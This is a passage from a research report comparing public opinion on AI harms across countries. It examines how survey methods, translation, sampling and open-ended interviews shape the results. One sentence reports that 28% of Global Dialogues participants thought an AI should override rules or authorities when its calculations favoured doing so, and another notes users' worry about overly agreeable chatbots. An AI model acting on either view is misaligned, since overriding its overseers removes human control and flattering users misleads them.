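Safety mattered about equally in all three areas, adding 12.1 points in the workplace, 11.8 in policing and 13.7 in warfare. The preference for international rules was more than twice as strong for warfare (5.0 points) as for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). People may want as much protection from everyday harms as from military ones, but see less need for other countries to adopt the same rules for everyday harms. The experiment had no separate area for loss of control, and the phrase "AI harms" does not specify which harms people wanted to be safe from.

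People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg treat this perception of risk as a mechanism behind the preference, but they randomly assigned only the proposals, not how risky people thought AI was, so their results don't show that frightening people would increase support for safety rules.

### Concerns and rules in six countries

An earlier choice experiment suggests that the harm people fear most isn't always the one they most want rules about. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents ranked their top three concerns from a list of seven risks, including existential risk. In a separate task, they chose between proposals for a global agreement on AI. The proposals differed in how many countries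 would take part, who would write the agreement, how it would be enforced, and which problem it would address.

Autonomous weapons and job losses were the most common top concerns, with existential risk around the middle of the seven. People in Britain and the United States seem to have been the most likely to name existential risk as their top concern, and people in Japan and India the least likely. In the choice task, agreements to protect personal data won the most support, even though few people had named privacy as their top concern. Gallego and colleagues can't fully explain this, but suggest that people may expect rules to work better for privacy. For example, someone may fear autonomous weapons more than data theft but doubt that a treaty would stop an army from building them. People's top concerns are therefore an unreliable guide to which rules they would support.

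*Preferences over AI Regulation*, a related study by Gallego and Kuo in the same six countries, tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government rules. All three kinds could change support for regulation in most of the countries, and arguments about costs reduced it the most in most policy areas. The support for AI rules that surveys find in these countries may therefore fall once opponents start talking about the costs.

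### Other publics

The experiments on rules included people in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but Hoes and Gilardi's included only Americans and Britons. Their results may not hold where people have heard less about AI. At the Harvard talk, newcomers changed their minds most, and the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues affected policy views among people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on the rest. In Kenya, where about half of adults had heard nothing about AI in 2025, headlines about extinction might have a much larger effect than in the United States. They might also make Kenyans worry less about other harms, or more about all of them, and an American average can't be used to tell which.

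Online samples also limit the findings, especially in India. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample, 58% of participants had a high level of education and only 5% had a low one. To correct for this, the researchers weighted some people so heavily that one Indian participant could count for as much as 17 average ones. The margin of error for the safety effect is therefore about 3.2 points in India, compared with 1.4 in China. In addition, 53% of Indian participants failed the attention test, the most in any country, and their inattention may have hidden part of a real preference for safety.

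## What people say in their own words and after discussion

In most of the surveys and experiments described so far, researchers chose the harms and respondents reacted to them. When people answer in their own words, a minority bring up catastrophe, far fewer than express concern about it when a pollster names it. Open-ended answers also include harms that most lists leave out, such as chatbots that flatter their users.

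### How open answers become percentages

To count open answers, researchers usually read some of them, draw up a list of themes and then assign every answer to one or more themes. If someone writes, "It will take my job and nobody will be able to stop it," one researcher might file the answer under jobs alone, and another under both jobs and loss of control.

The result also depends on how broad the themes are. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 American adults, a sample that matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views. They mentioned job losses 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, false information 55 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. A decline in inventive thinking (42 mentions) and overreliance on AI (20) were separate themes. Combined as "loss of human abilities", they would have ranked third, ahead of false information.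 Every theme also covers at least ten participants, so a fear shared by fewer than ten people would not appear as a separate theme.

AI systems now do much of this sorting and some of the interviewing. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 80,508 of its users and classified their answers. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In April 2026 an AI interviewer run by YouGov questioned 1,263 adults in the United Kingdom, and AI again identified the themes in their answers.

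YouGov and Anthropic defined catastrophic risk differently. YouGov's theme of "safety and catastrophic risk" includes military use, and 26% of its interviewees raised it. Anthropic has a narrower theme, existential risk, which 6.7% raised, and puts autonomous weapons under malicious use, with scams and hacking. Someone who fears autonomous weapons would therefore count towards the catastrophic theme in YouGov's study but not in Anthropic's.

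The same set of interviews can produce different figures for the same concern. Anthropic found that 27% of people were worried that AI is unreliable when it classified their concerns, but 37% when it looked for unreliability as a drawback anywhere in the interview.

Claude sorted interviews in 70 languages, which few research teams could manage. But if an AI system misreads a certain kind of answer, it may misread thousands of them in the same way. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, reviewed its 2025 work in *Democracy and AI*. The review says language models used as judges are "individually fragile and prone to biased outputs", and recommends checking them against evidence and using several different models.

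### Interviews with Claude users

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and people in 159 countries did. Claude first asked what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". People raised an average of 2.3 concerns each.

Unreliability was the most common concern, followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Existential risk was the least common of the 13 main concerns, though about 5,400 people (6.7%) raised it. About 11% had no concerns.

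| Region | Interviews (about) | Raised jobs or the economy | Not positive about AI overall | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6% | 34.5% | Weak governance of AI 18%; no concerns 8% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 24.3% | 35.5% | Weak governance of AI 19%; no concerns 8% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5% | 35.6% | Surveillance and privacy 17%; no concerns 9% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9% | 34.5% | Weaker thinking skills 18%; loss of meaning 13%; surveillance and privacy 7% |
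| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5% | 30.8% | No concerns 17% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5% | 26.3% | Fewer concerns of most kinds |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2% | 24.2% | No concerns 18% |

Anthropic found that people in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America were less likely to raise what it calls abstract concerns, including existential risk. People in these regions also raised fewer concerns in general, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they give existential risk a lower priority or that catastrophe is a Western worry.

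Anthropic interviewed Claude users, who don't represent the general public because they have an internet connection and most have found AI useful enough to keep using it. In the ISSP survey of 29 countries, Filipinos were the most worried about jobs, at 82%. In Anthropic's interviews, people in Southeast Asia raised jobs less often (19%) than Western Europeans did. Filipinos who use Claude may have less reason to fear for their work than other Filipinos, though the two studies also asked different questions.

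The overall percentages mainly reflect rich regions, because about 49,000 of the 80,000 interviews were with people in Europe, North America and Oceania. Anthropic appears to have counted every interview equally rather than adjusting for population, since weighting the regional figures for jobs by the number of interviews gives 22.2%, close to the published total of 22.3%.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product whose users it interviewed. Its own AI conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, and its staff chose which quotations to publish. The company acknowledges that the order of the questions may have encouraged hopeful answers. Someone who has just wished for help with paperwork is also more likely to think next of paperwork errors than of human extinction. Even so, the company published some unflattering answers, including one from a South Korean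 who had confided in Claude instead of a friend and lost the friend. The study is useful for learning which kinds of harm users have in mind, but much less useful for estimating how many people in a country fear each one.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues aim to sample the whole world. Prolific, the company Hoes and Gilardi used for their experiments, recruits about 1,000 participants for each round. Banks (2025) describes the method in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, published by Prolific. Prolific fills each region in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, supplies 8.5% of the participants. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Elsewhere it accepts people from any country in the region until the places are filled.

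Participants spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online platform that translates between seven languages. They answer ordinary survey questions and write replies to open ones. They then vote on other people's replies, by agreeing or disagreeing with one or choosing between two. In the last step, participants see what share of the group agrees with their own reply, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which is about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders on the same platform.

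Voting avoids part of the sorting problem, because the participants themselves show which replies they agree with. But nobody can read 1,000 replies in half an hour, so Remesh uses a predictive algorithm to rank them by consensus. A figure such as "60% agreement" therefore probably includes estimates of how people would have voted on replies they never saw.

The eighth and latest round had 1,041 participants in 64 countries and was about the wealth AI might create. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 60% expected AI to make good jobs scarcer within a decade and 40% expected their own job to be automated. Asked to choose between a society that guarantees everyone a job and one that guarantees everyone an income, 52% chose jobs and 39% income. Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America.

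The votes on people's reasons varied much more. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income could lead to dullness, violence and a loss of meaning. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed, compared with 74% of participants in Western Asia. These groups may be small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, people who give pollsters the same answer about job losses may have different harms in mind, such as poverty or idleness.

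Regions also differed on compensation. Asked why people should share in AI's wealth, 46% of participants overall said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% said that sharing would make up for lost jobs. In the Middle East and North Africa, however, 50% chose lost jobs, and in Europe slightly more participants chose lost jobs (41%) than shared knowledge (39%). Participants in sub-Saharan Africa were the most optimistic, with 80% expecting AI's benefits to reach their region.

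A round about wealth can't show how people rank catastrophic harms, but earlier rounds covered other subjects, and the Collective Intelligence Project found widespread concern about unfairness and false information across cultures. In *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers the first seven rounds, the project reports that 87% of participants feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. The project also reports that 28% of participants thought an AI system should set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when its calculations favoured doing so, which other people might call a loss of control.

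### How well the Dialogues represent the world

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Its own measurements are less flattering. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, who works for the project, scores a sample by comparing each group's share of it (pᵢ) with the group's share of the world's population (qᵢ):

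index = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A perfect match scores 1. If 60% of the world's people lived in one country and 40% in a second, and a sample drew 80% from the first and 20% from the second, the index would be 1 − ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. To match the world, 20% of the sample would have to come from the second country instead of the first.

For groups defined by country, gender and age together, the first seven rounds averaged 0.34. Because there are more than 2,600 such groups, even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, but 0.34 is still in the range Hadfield labels poor. The samples scored much higher by continent, at 0.83.

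Researchers can correct a poor match with weights, as Lundgren and Tallberg did in India, but the results then depend heavily on a few individuals. Hadfield estimates that after such a correction, a round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189. This raises the margin of error from 3 points to about 7. The share expecting fewer good jobs was 55% in the project's report on the first seven rounds and 60% in the eighth round, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

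Weighting also can't add people who never took part. Two thirds of the eighth round's participants were under 35, and 98% encountered AI at least once a week. The many Kenyans who told Pew they had heard nothing about AI would rarely appear in such a sample. The Dialogues are therefore better evidence about young, connected people in many countries than about those countries' whole populations.

### Deliberation in India and elsewhere

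People may answer differently after they have had time to learn about a subject. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with Stanford University, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again.

*Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) describes a national poll of this kind. The organisers first surveyed 1,068 people, of whom 570 joined either the deliberation or a control group. After deliberating, 271 people completed the final survey. These 271 answered more factual questions about AI correctly than before. Support for letting users choose and update what an AI system remembers about them rose by 17.9%, the largest increase. Participants also became more willing to accept unprompted nudges from AI, but less willing to let AI agents act alone when it wasn't clear what the agents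 were doing.

Deliberation thus made Indians more open to some uses of AI and more demanding about safeguards. A November 2025 forum with 503 people from India and the United States had a similar result. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about AI agents in medicine and finance, but became more open to them if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people in both countries also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, and preferred agents adapted to their culture.

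Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research found Deliberative Polling can increase optimism about AI. After the Harvard talk on extinction, by contrast, newcomers raised their estimates of the danger. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Harvard speakers made a case about human extinction, while the deliberating groups discussed how AI assistants and agents should behave.

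Technology companies helped to set that agenda. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere were partners in the 2025 forum. Sulots describes an earlier forum, a collaboration between Meta and Stanford, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the future of chatbots. Tsoi reports in *Comparing African Voices on AI* that participants in South Africa and Nigeria likewise discussed which tasks AI agents should do and how independently. Outside academics and civil society groups checked the 2025 briefing materials for balance, but answers to questions about products don't show whether informed Indians or Nigerians would rank loss of control above unemployment.

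### Whether people raise catastrophe unasked

Some people raise catastrophe without being prompted. Loss of control was the fourth most common fear among the 330 Americans, and if each mention came from a different person, 15% raised it. The share was 6.7% among Claude users and 26% among YouGov's interviewees. Some of Public First's respondents in 15 countries also described AI taking control. By comparison, when Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 73% said they were.

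These levels can't be compared across studies, because a long interview gives people more time to think of harms than a single question does. Comparing two harms within the same study is safer. The 330 Americans mentioned jobs about three times as often as loss of control, and Claude users mentioned jobs about three times as often as existential risk. In YouGov's interviews, the gap was only 31% to 26%. Including military use probably narrowed the gap. YouGov's opening question may have narrowed it too, because asking people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies invites bigger subjects than asking about their own hopes. YouGov's interviewees had also chosen to talk about AI and don't represent the country.

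People who raised catastrophe in YouGov's interviews mentioned it about six times on average. They may have felt strongly about it, but the AI interviewer adapted its questions to earlier answers, which may have kept them on the subject.

The share of people who cite everyday harms falls just as much when they aren't prompted, and the ranking of those harms changes. The next table compares Claude users' answers with those from the 47-country study, in which researchers named each harm.

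| Harm | Concerned when asked, 47 countries | Raised by Claude users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate or unreliable results | 77% | 27% |
| Job loss (for Claude users, jobs and the economy) | 80% | 22% |
| Loss of skills | 82% | 16% |
| False information | 82% | 14% |
| Loss of privacy | 82% | 13% |
| Loss of human contact (for Claude users, wellbeing and dependency) | 83% | 11% |
| Bias | 68% | 5% |
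| Environmental impact | 69% | 4% |

Prompted questions seem to make concerns look more equal than they are in people's minds. Only 15 points separate the top and bottom of the prompted list, while Claude users raised unreliability more than six times as often as environmental damage, though the themes don't match exactly and the two groups are very different. Most Americans told Pew that AI would make personal data less secure, but the 330 Americans who wrote down their own fears mentioned privacy only 17 times.

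The fact that few people mention catastrophe in open answers is therefore not evidence that they dismiss it. Few people mention biased decisions either, and that does not mean that hardly anyone minds them.

### Harms that lists leave out

In open answers, people raise some harms that pollsters rarely list. Among Claude users, 12% feared that AI would take away the meaning of human life or creative work, and 11% feared that it was too agreeable and would encourage delusions. Another 12% complained that AI was too restricted, which is nearly the opposite of a safety concern. In the American study, 19 of the fears were about AI gaining consciousness.

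In the eighth Global Dialogue, 59% of financially comfortable participants expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 40% of those who were struggling financially. Participants in sub-Saharan Africa were optimistic about AI's benefits but named a lack of support for local languages and poor cultural fit as barriers. The 47-country study asked about unequal access, but people can have full access to an AI system that works badly in their language.

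Dependence on foreign companies is harder to find in what ordinary people say. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviewed 150 studies and found that writing about Africa often dealt with reliance on Western technology and with "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from local people's data. Those are mainly the concerns of scholars and policymakers, and Frimpong searched only in English. Only 2% of Claude users raised geopolitics, the nearest theme in Anthropic's results, though people who object to relying on an American company's AI are less likely to use Claude.

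The Global Dialogues have a similar gap. They run in seven languages, so people who speak none of these can't take part, although they may have the most to say about AI that doesn't work in their language.

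## How far the differences between countries are real, and what explains them

In 2025, 49% of Australians but only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Part of that gap may come from how the survey was done rather than from real differences in opinion. Pew reached nearly all its Australian respondents online and its South Korean ones by telephone, and it had to translate "concerned" and "excited" into Korean. Explaining why countries differ is of little use before checking how much of the difference the survey methods could have produced.

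### Telephone, home visit or screen

Survey mode and national income overlapped almost completely in Pew's 2025 survey. The table groups the national results from Poushter and colleagues by mode and gives both values where the two online countries, Australia and the United States, differ.

| Pew, 2025 (median % of adults) | Countries | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
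| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online | 2 | 49 and 50 | 38 | 13 and 10 | 0 and 1 |
| Telephone | 13 | 35 | 46 | 16 | 2 |
| Face to face | 10 | 30.5 | 40 | 16.5 | 10 |

Concern was highest where people answered online and lowest where they were interviewed face to face. The survey method could explain some of this difference, because people often give more positive answers to a live interviewer than to a website. Income could explain it equally well, and Pew's results can't separate the two effects because Pew did no phone interviews in middle-income countries. Israel, the only rich country with face-to-face interviews, had the third-lowest share of mainly concerned people. That fits an effect of survey method, but Israel differs from Germany or Canada in many other ways.

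Whether people were interviewed face to face or by telephone probably affected how many gave no answer. In every country with face-to-face interviews, about 5% or more gave no answer, while the highest share in any country with telephone interviews was about 6%, in Poland. Israel's 16% was close to the 20% in Nigeria and Turkey, although Israelis are richer and had heard more about AI.

The order of the answers may matter too. In the American version of the question (Pew Research Center, 2026), the first two answers appear in random order and "equally concerned and excited" always comes last. People who hear a list tend to pick the last answers, while people who read one tend to pick from the top. If Pew's telephone interviewers also read "equally concerned and excited" last, that would help explain why it was more popular by telephone than online.

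Pew again mixed phone, in-person and online surveys in 2026, so Lippert's finding that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries may also reflect differences in survey method. To measure the effect of method, a pollster would have to randomly assign people in one country to be surveyed by phone, in person or online. Without such a test, the five-point gap between rich and middle-income countries in 2025 is too small to rely on.

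Pew Research Center names Gallup as one of the organisations that directed its interviews in spring 2026. Interview quality is therefore unlikely to explain why Pew's results were less hopeful than those Diego-Rosell published the same month.

### Who answered, and when

Online panels consist of people who have internet access and have signed up to answer questions. In poorer countries, these people tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. When Pew interviewed Indians face to face, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. An online panel in India will include few people who have not heard of AI.

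Greece shows how much this can matter. People there who are online almost constantly are far less concerned than everyone else (20% against 52%), and the national figure is 47%, so they make up about 16% of the population (0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 52 ≈ 47). A panel of only these people would have put Greece next to India and Israel instead of among the five most worried countries. Few panels are that one-sided, but a much milder imbalance could still move a country several places.

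A panel of heavy internet users will usually make a country look calmer about AI overall than it is, but it will probably make a middle-income country look more worried about jobs. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were less sure what would happen. S&P Global (2026) found that two thirds of adult internet users in India thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China. The Indian figure probably overstates fear in the whole population by more than the American one does, because far more Indians are offline.

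A sample that matches the population can still mislead if the question doesn't apply to many of the people in it. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports on a 2025 survey by the Gallup International Association, which is separate from Gallup. In Pakistan, 13% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing their jobs, but 52% were not doing paid work and nearly 26% could not or would not answer. Only 23% gave an answer about their own job, and 57% of those were worried (13 ÷ 23). Pakistan could rank among the calmest countries or the more anxious ones, depending on which percentage is used.

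Differences in interview dates add another error to the ISSP results on jobs, since the interviews ranged from late 2022 to early 2026. If worry about jobs ever rose as fast as Americans' overall concern did between 2022 and 2023, two publics with the same views could appear to differ by 14 points because one was interviewed a year later. Bautista and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a snapshot of attitudes at the time of the interviews, but that time varied across the 29 surveys.

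### What people have in mind

People can also answer differently because they think of different things when they hear "AI". *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes how Gallup tested its draft questions on 48 people, both AI users and non-users, in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. Local interviewers explored how each person had understood the questions and arrived at an answer. Gallup was preparing its 2026 World Poll, which covers AI in more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products.

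Participants generally took AI to mean chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems that businesses use to make predictions, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean any kind of AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot has little reason to think of facial recognition, loan decisions or weapons when a pollster asks how she feels about AI.

Gallup also tested an abstract definition, in which AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped them. Gallup's final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. In 2025 Pew's interviewers had read out a definition much like the one Gallup abandoned. Any confusion would have mattered most in India and Kenya, where many people were hearing about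 AI for the first time.

Gallup's definition of AI, based on chatbots and image generators, has the disadvantage of drawing attention to the technology's convenient side. This may be another reason Gallup's respondents were more hopeful than Pew's.

When Gallup asked participants in the testing whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose. An Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the fifteenth employee of his company, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was worried about people early in their careers but not very worried personally. In the final questionnaire, Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

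Many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers, so Gallup kept them in the survey and is monitoring how well they understand it. Forty-eight interviews are enough to find faults in a question, but far too few to estimate how common each reaction is or to compare the four countries.

### Translation and habits of answering

A translator's choice of words can change a result without readers of the English report seeing it. German, for example, has no exact equivalent of "excited". *Begeistert* (enthusiastic) is stronger, and *aufgeregt* can also mean nervous, which would blur the contrast Pew wants to draw. The ISSP relies on its national organisations' knowledge of translation. They know how people in their countries speak, but they may choose words of slightly different strength.

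Researchers who ask several questions about the same worry can check for such errors. If Koreans who report strong worry on nine questions report unusually little on the tenth, the Korean wording of the tenth is probably faulty. Pew measures overall mood with a single question, so researchers can't check it this way.

People also differ in how they answer survey questions. Some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, and some prefer the ends of a scale while others avoid them. Researchers who compare countries have often found a preference for middle answers in East Asia and for extreme ones in Latin America. How much these habits distort the results depends on the question.

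| Measure | Habit of agreeing | Habit of choosing the middle or the ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: concerned, excited or equally both | Little effect, since no answer means "yes" | Large effect, since many people can choose the middle |
| Gallup: yes or no for each feeling | Raises both worry and happiness | No effect, since there are only two answers |
| ISSP: share very or somewhat worried about jobs | Some effect, if people hear the question as a suggestion | Moderate effect, since people can choose the neutral answer |
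| GlobeScan: share calling AI's dangers "very serious" | Some effect | Large effect, since only the strongest answer counts |

South Korea and Japan had the highest shares of people choosing Pew's middle answer in 2025, with Germany close behind. Germany's result casts some doubt on the explanation that South Koreans and Japanese have a cultural preference for middle answers.

Habits of answering surveys explain less of the unusual worry that the ISSP found in the Philippines. People reported discomfort with driverless cars or robotic surgery by choosing a number from 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a wish to agree would not lead anyone to do that. A preference for extreme answers could have led some Filipinos to choose 0, but it would have led others to choose 10.

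Ipsos (2026) found that people in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia were among the most worried about environmental collapse and also especially willing to say that AI's progress outweighs its harms. A public that tends to agree with statements would give both answers, but so would one that thinks its present situation is bad and hopes technology will improve it.

Some people may also worry more than others about everything. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed the answers of 5,255 Americans to an earlier Pew survey. Those who were more alarmed about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on the road as more serious. The researchers take this as support for the cultural theory of risk, in which people's general view of the world shapes how they see all kinds of hazards. But the same pattern would appear if some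 people tend to choose strong answers whatever the question.

### Countries that researchers seldom reach

Of the 29 countries in the ISSP data, 19 are in Europe, one is in Africa and none is in Latin America. Only India, the Philippines and South Africa are middle-income. The average share of people who worry about jobs, about 60%, is therefore closer to a European average than to a world average. Bautista and colleagues acknowledge this when they call it a benchmark for the participating countries.

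Pew's 2025 survey covered a wider spread of countries but no Arab country. Neither survey covered China, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each of which has more than 100 million people. Most of what pollsters know about Chinese opinion on AI comes from online panels, which they can't check against interviews with people who are offline.

Gallup's World Poll should fill many of these gaps, since it covers more than 140 countries, compared with the 37 in the results Diego-Rosell published in September. People in war zones and closed dictatorships will still be the hardest to interview, and they may have particular reasons to fear military AI or surveillance.

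### How much of the variation lies between countries

Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers to the ISSP's questions on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest is variation among people in the same country. Countries can still differ widely on a given question, and about 43% of Finns and 82% of Filipinos were worried about jobs.

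Differences between countries can account for a small share of the total variation in answers even when the gaps between countries are large, because people within each country also disagree. If 40% of people are worried in one country and 80% in another of equal size, then 60% are worried overall, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country lies 20 points from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.2² = 0.04. This is a sixth of the total, even though the countries are 40 points apart.

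Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which places each person on a hidden scale of worry. People whose position is above a certain threshold answer that they are worried. The average position differs from country to country, and individuals are spread around their country's average with a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If *v* is the variance between the country averages, the usual formula for the share between countries is

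share = v / (v + 3.29).

For a share of 6%, *v* is 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94 ≈ 0.21, and the standard deviation is √0.21 ≈ 0.46. The hidden scale is in log-odds, so an average country with 60% worried is at log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A country one standard deviation higher is at 0.87, or about 70% worried, and a country one standard deviation lower is at −0.05, or about 49%.

| Country's distance from the average (standard deviations) | Share worried |
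| --- | --- |
| −2 | 37% |
| −1 | 49% |
| 0 | 60% |
| +1 | 70% |
| +2 | 79% |

In such a model, between 49% and 70% of people would be worried in about two thirds of countries, and between 37% and 79% in nearly all. The real results are similar, though the Philippines is a little further from the average than expected.

The 5 to 7% also includes any effects of differences in interview dates, survey modes and translations, so the part due to real differences of opinion may be smaller. But most of the countries are European and rich, and the share might well be larger with more countries from Africa, Latin America and South Asia.

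People within a country disagree so much that national averages describe individuals poorly. Rafe and colleagues sorted Americans by their answers to nine questions about AI and found four groups. They classed 29% as extremely alarmed, 43% as concerned but pragmatic, 18% as moderately sceptical and 11% as ambivalent. Extremely alarmed Americans may have more in common with worried Greeks than with ambivalent Americans.

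### Differences that appear in several surveys

A difference between countries is more believable if surveys with different methods find it, as they do with the high level of worry in rich English-speaking countries. Pew found it by telephone and online, and GlobeScan found it among young people. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports it for worry about future careers. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes distrust as "almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world".

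The contrast between rich and poor countries depends much more on the question asked. Pew's 2025 survey found a small gap in overall concern, which is hard to separate from differences in how people were surveyed. Morning Consult found a much larger gap in trust. Net trust, the share who trust minus the share who distrust, averaged about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. But a survey that reaches mainly people with internet access would tend to find high trust in those regions.

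### Income and exposed jobs

National income explains expectations about jobs better than it explains overall mood. The three publics most pessimistic about jobs in Pew's 2026 survey were all in rich countries. TechSpot suggests that people in wealthier regions fear for white-collar jobs. Chatbots can already draft letters and write software, but they can't harvest maize, so an economy with many office workers has more jobs that AI could do.

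Much of the difference between countries in expectations about AI and jobs reflects uncertainty rather than optimism. Across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. People in middle-income countries are less likely to predict job losses, but few of them predict gains. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected job losses. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains than losses, by 27% to 26%.

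The theory also does not explain people's fears for their own jobs well, since these seem to be at least as common in poorer countries as in richer ones. Many of the worried internet users in India may do office or software work that is exposed to AI. If so, the types of jobs in a country would matter more than its income.

Income explains little of the difference in overall mood, since rich countries differ so much among themselves. Pew Research Center's income classes, which it takes from the World Bank, are also very broad. The middle-income class includes Kenya, where output per person is about $2,200 a year, and much richer countries such as Argentina and Turkey.

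### Awareness and use

People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links this to their fears for jobs. According to The News International, she says people who know more about AI are more likely to believe it will eliminate jobs. Pew found this pattern within countries as well as between them, which strengthens the explanation. But people who already worry about their jobs may follow AI news more closely, so evidence that people's views changed after they heard more about AI would strengthen it further.

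Awareness explains overall concern much less well. Across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned was about 0.36. Among the 16 high-income countries it was 0.25, or about −0.1 without South Korea. Within many countries, the people who have heard most about AI are more enthusiastic.

Using AI has no consistent effect on people's opinion of it either. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users within a year, according to Morning Consult, and trust rose at the same time. Americans also found more uses for AI but grew more negative about it.

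### Hopes of growth and trust in government

GZERO Media links optimism in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil to the hope that AI will bring economic growth and wider access to opportunities. That hope could explain why people there expect AI to benefit society even when some fear for their own jobs. A Nigerian software developer, for instance, may expect AI to replace some colleagues but also to bring foreign customers.

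Ipsos suggests that people's attitudes to the status quo may also explain some of the excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America. People who are dissatisfied with their lives may welcome rapid change because they have less to lose from it than people who are content. This would fit the combination of environmental fear and hope for AI in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people how satisfied they are with their country and what they expect from AI.

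Singapore doesn't fit the idea that poverty makes people hopeful about AI. It is much richer than Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists them together as the four countries where more than 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People can expect profound change without welcoming it, but Stanford HAI also counts all four among the most optimistic countries.

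Trust in government is more closely related to concern. Across the 25 countries in 2025, the correlation between the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and the share who were mainly concerned about AI was about −0.51. Trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%, and highest in India, at 89%. Without these two countries, the correlation weakens to about −0.35.

People who trust their government may worry less about AI because they expect it to deal with the dangers. People who see few dangers in AI could also trust their government more because they think AI is easy to regulate. In Greece, 51% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Being satisfied with the government in general could also make people both trust it on AI and worry less. In most of the countries, supporters of the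 governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI.

Australia and Canada are exceptions to the pattern. Almost two thirds of people in each country trusted their government to regulate AI, but nearly half were mainly concerned about AI. Japan is the opposite kind of exception, because only 41% trusted their government to regulate AI but only 28% were mainly concerned about it.

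### Culture

"Culture" is more useful as an explanation when it refers to something specific that researchers can test. Otherwise it can easily become a label for whatever other explanations don't account for. The idea that Asians are generally confident in technology, for example, doesn't fit the ISSP results. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robotic surgery, but Filipinos were not.

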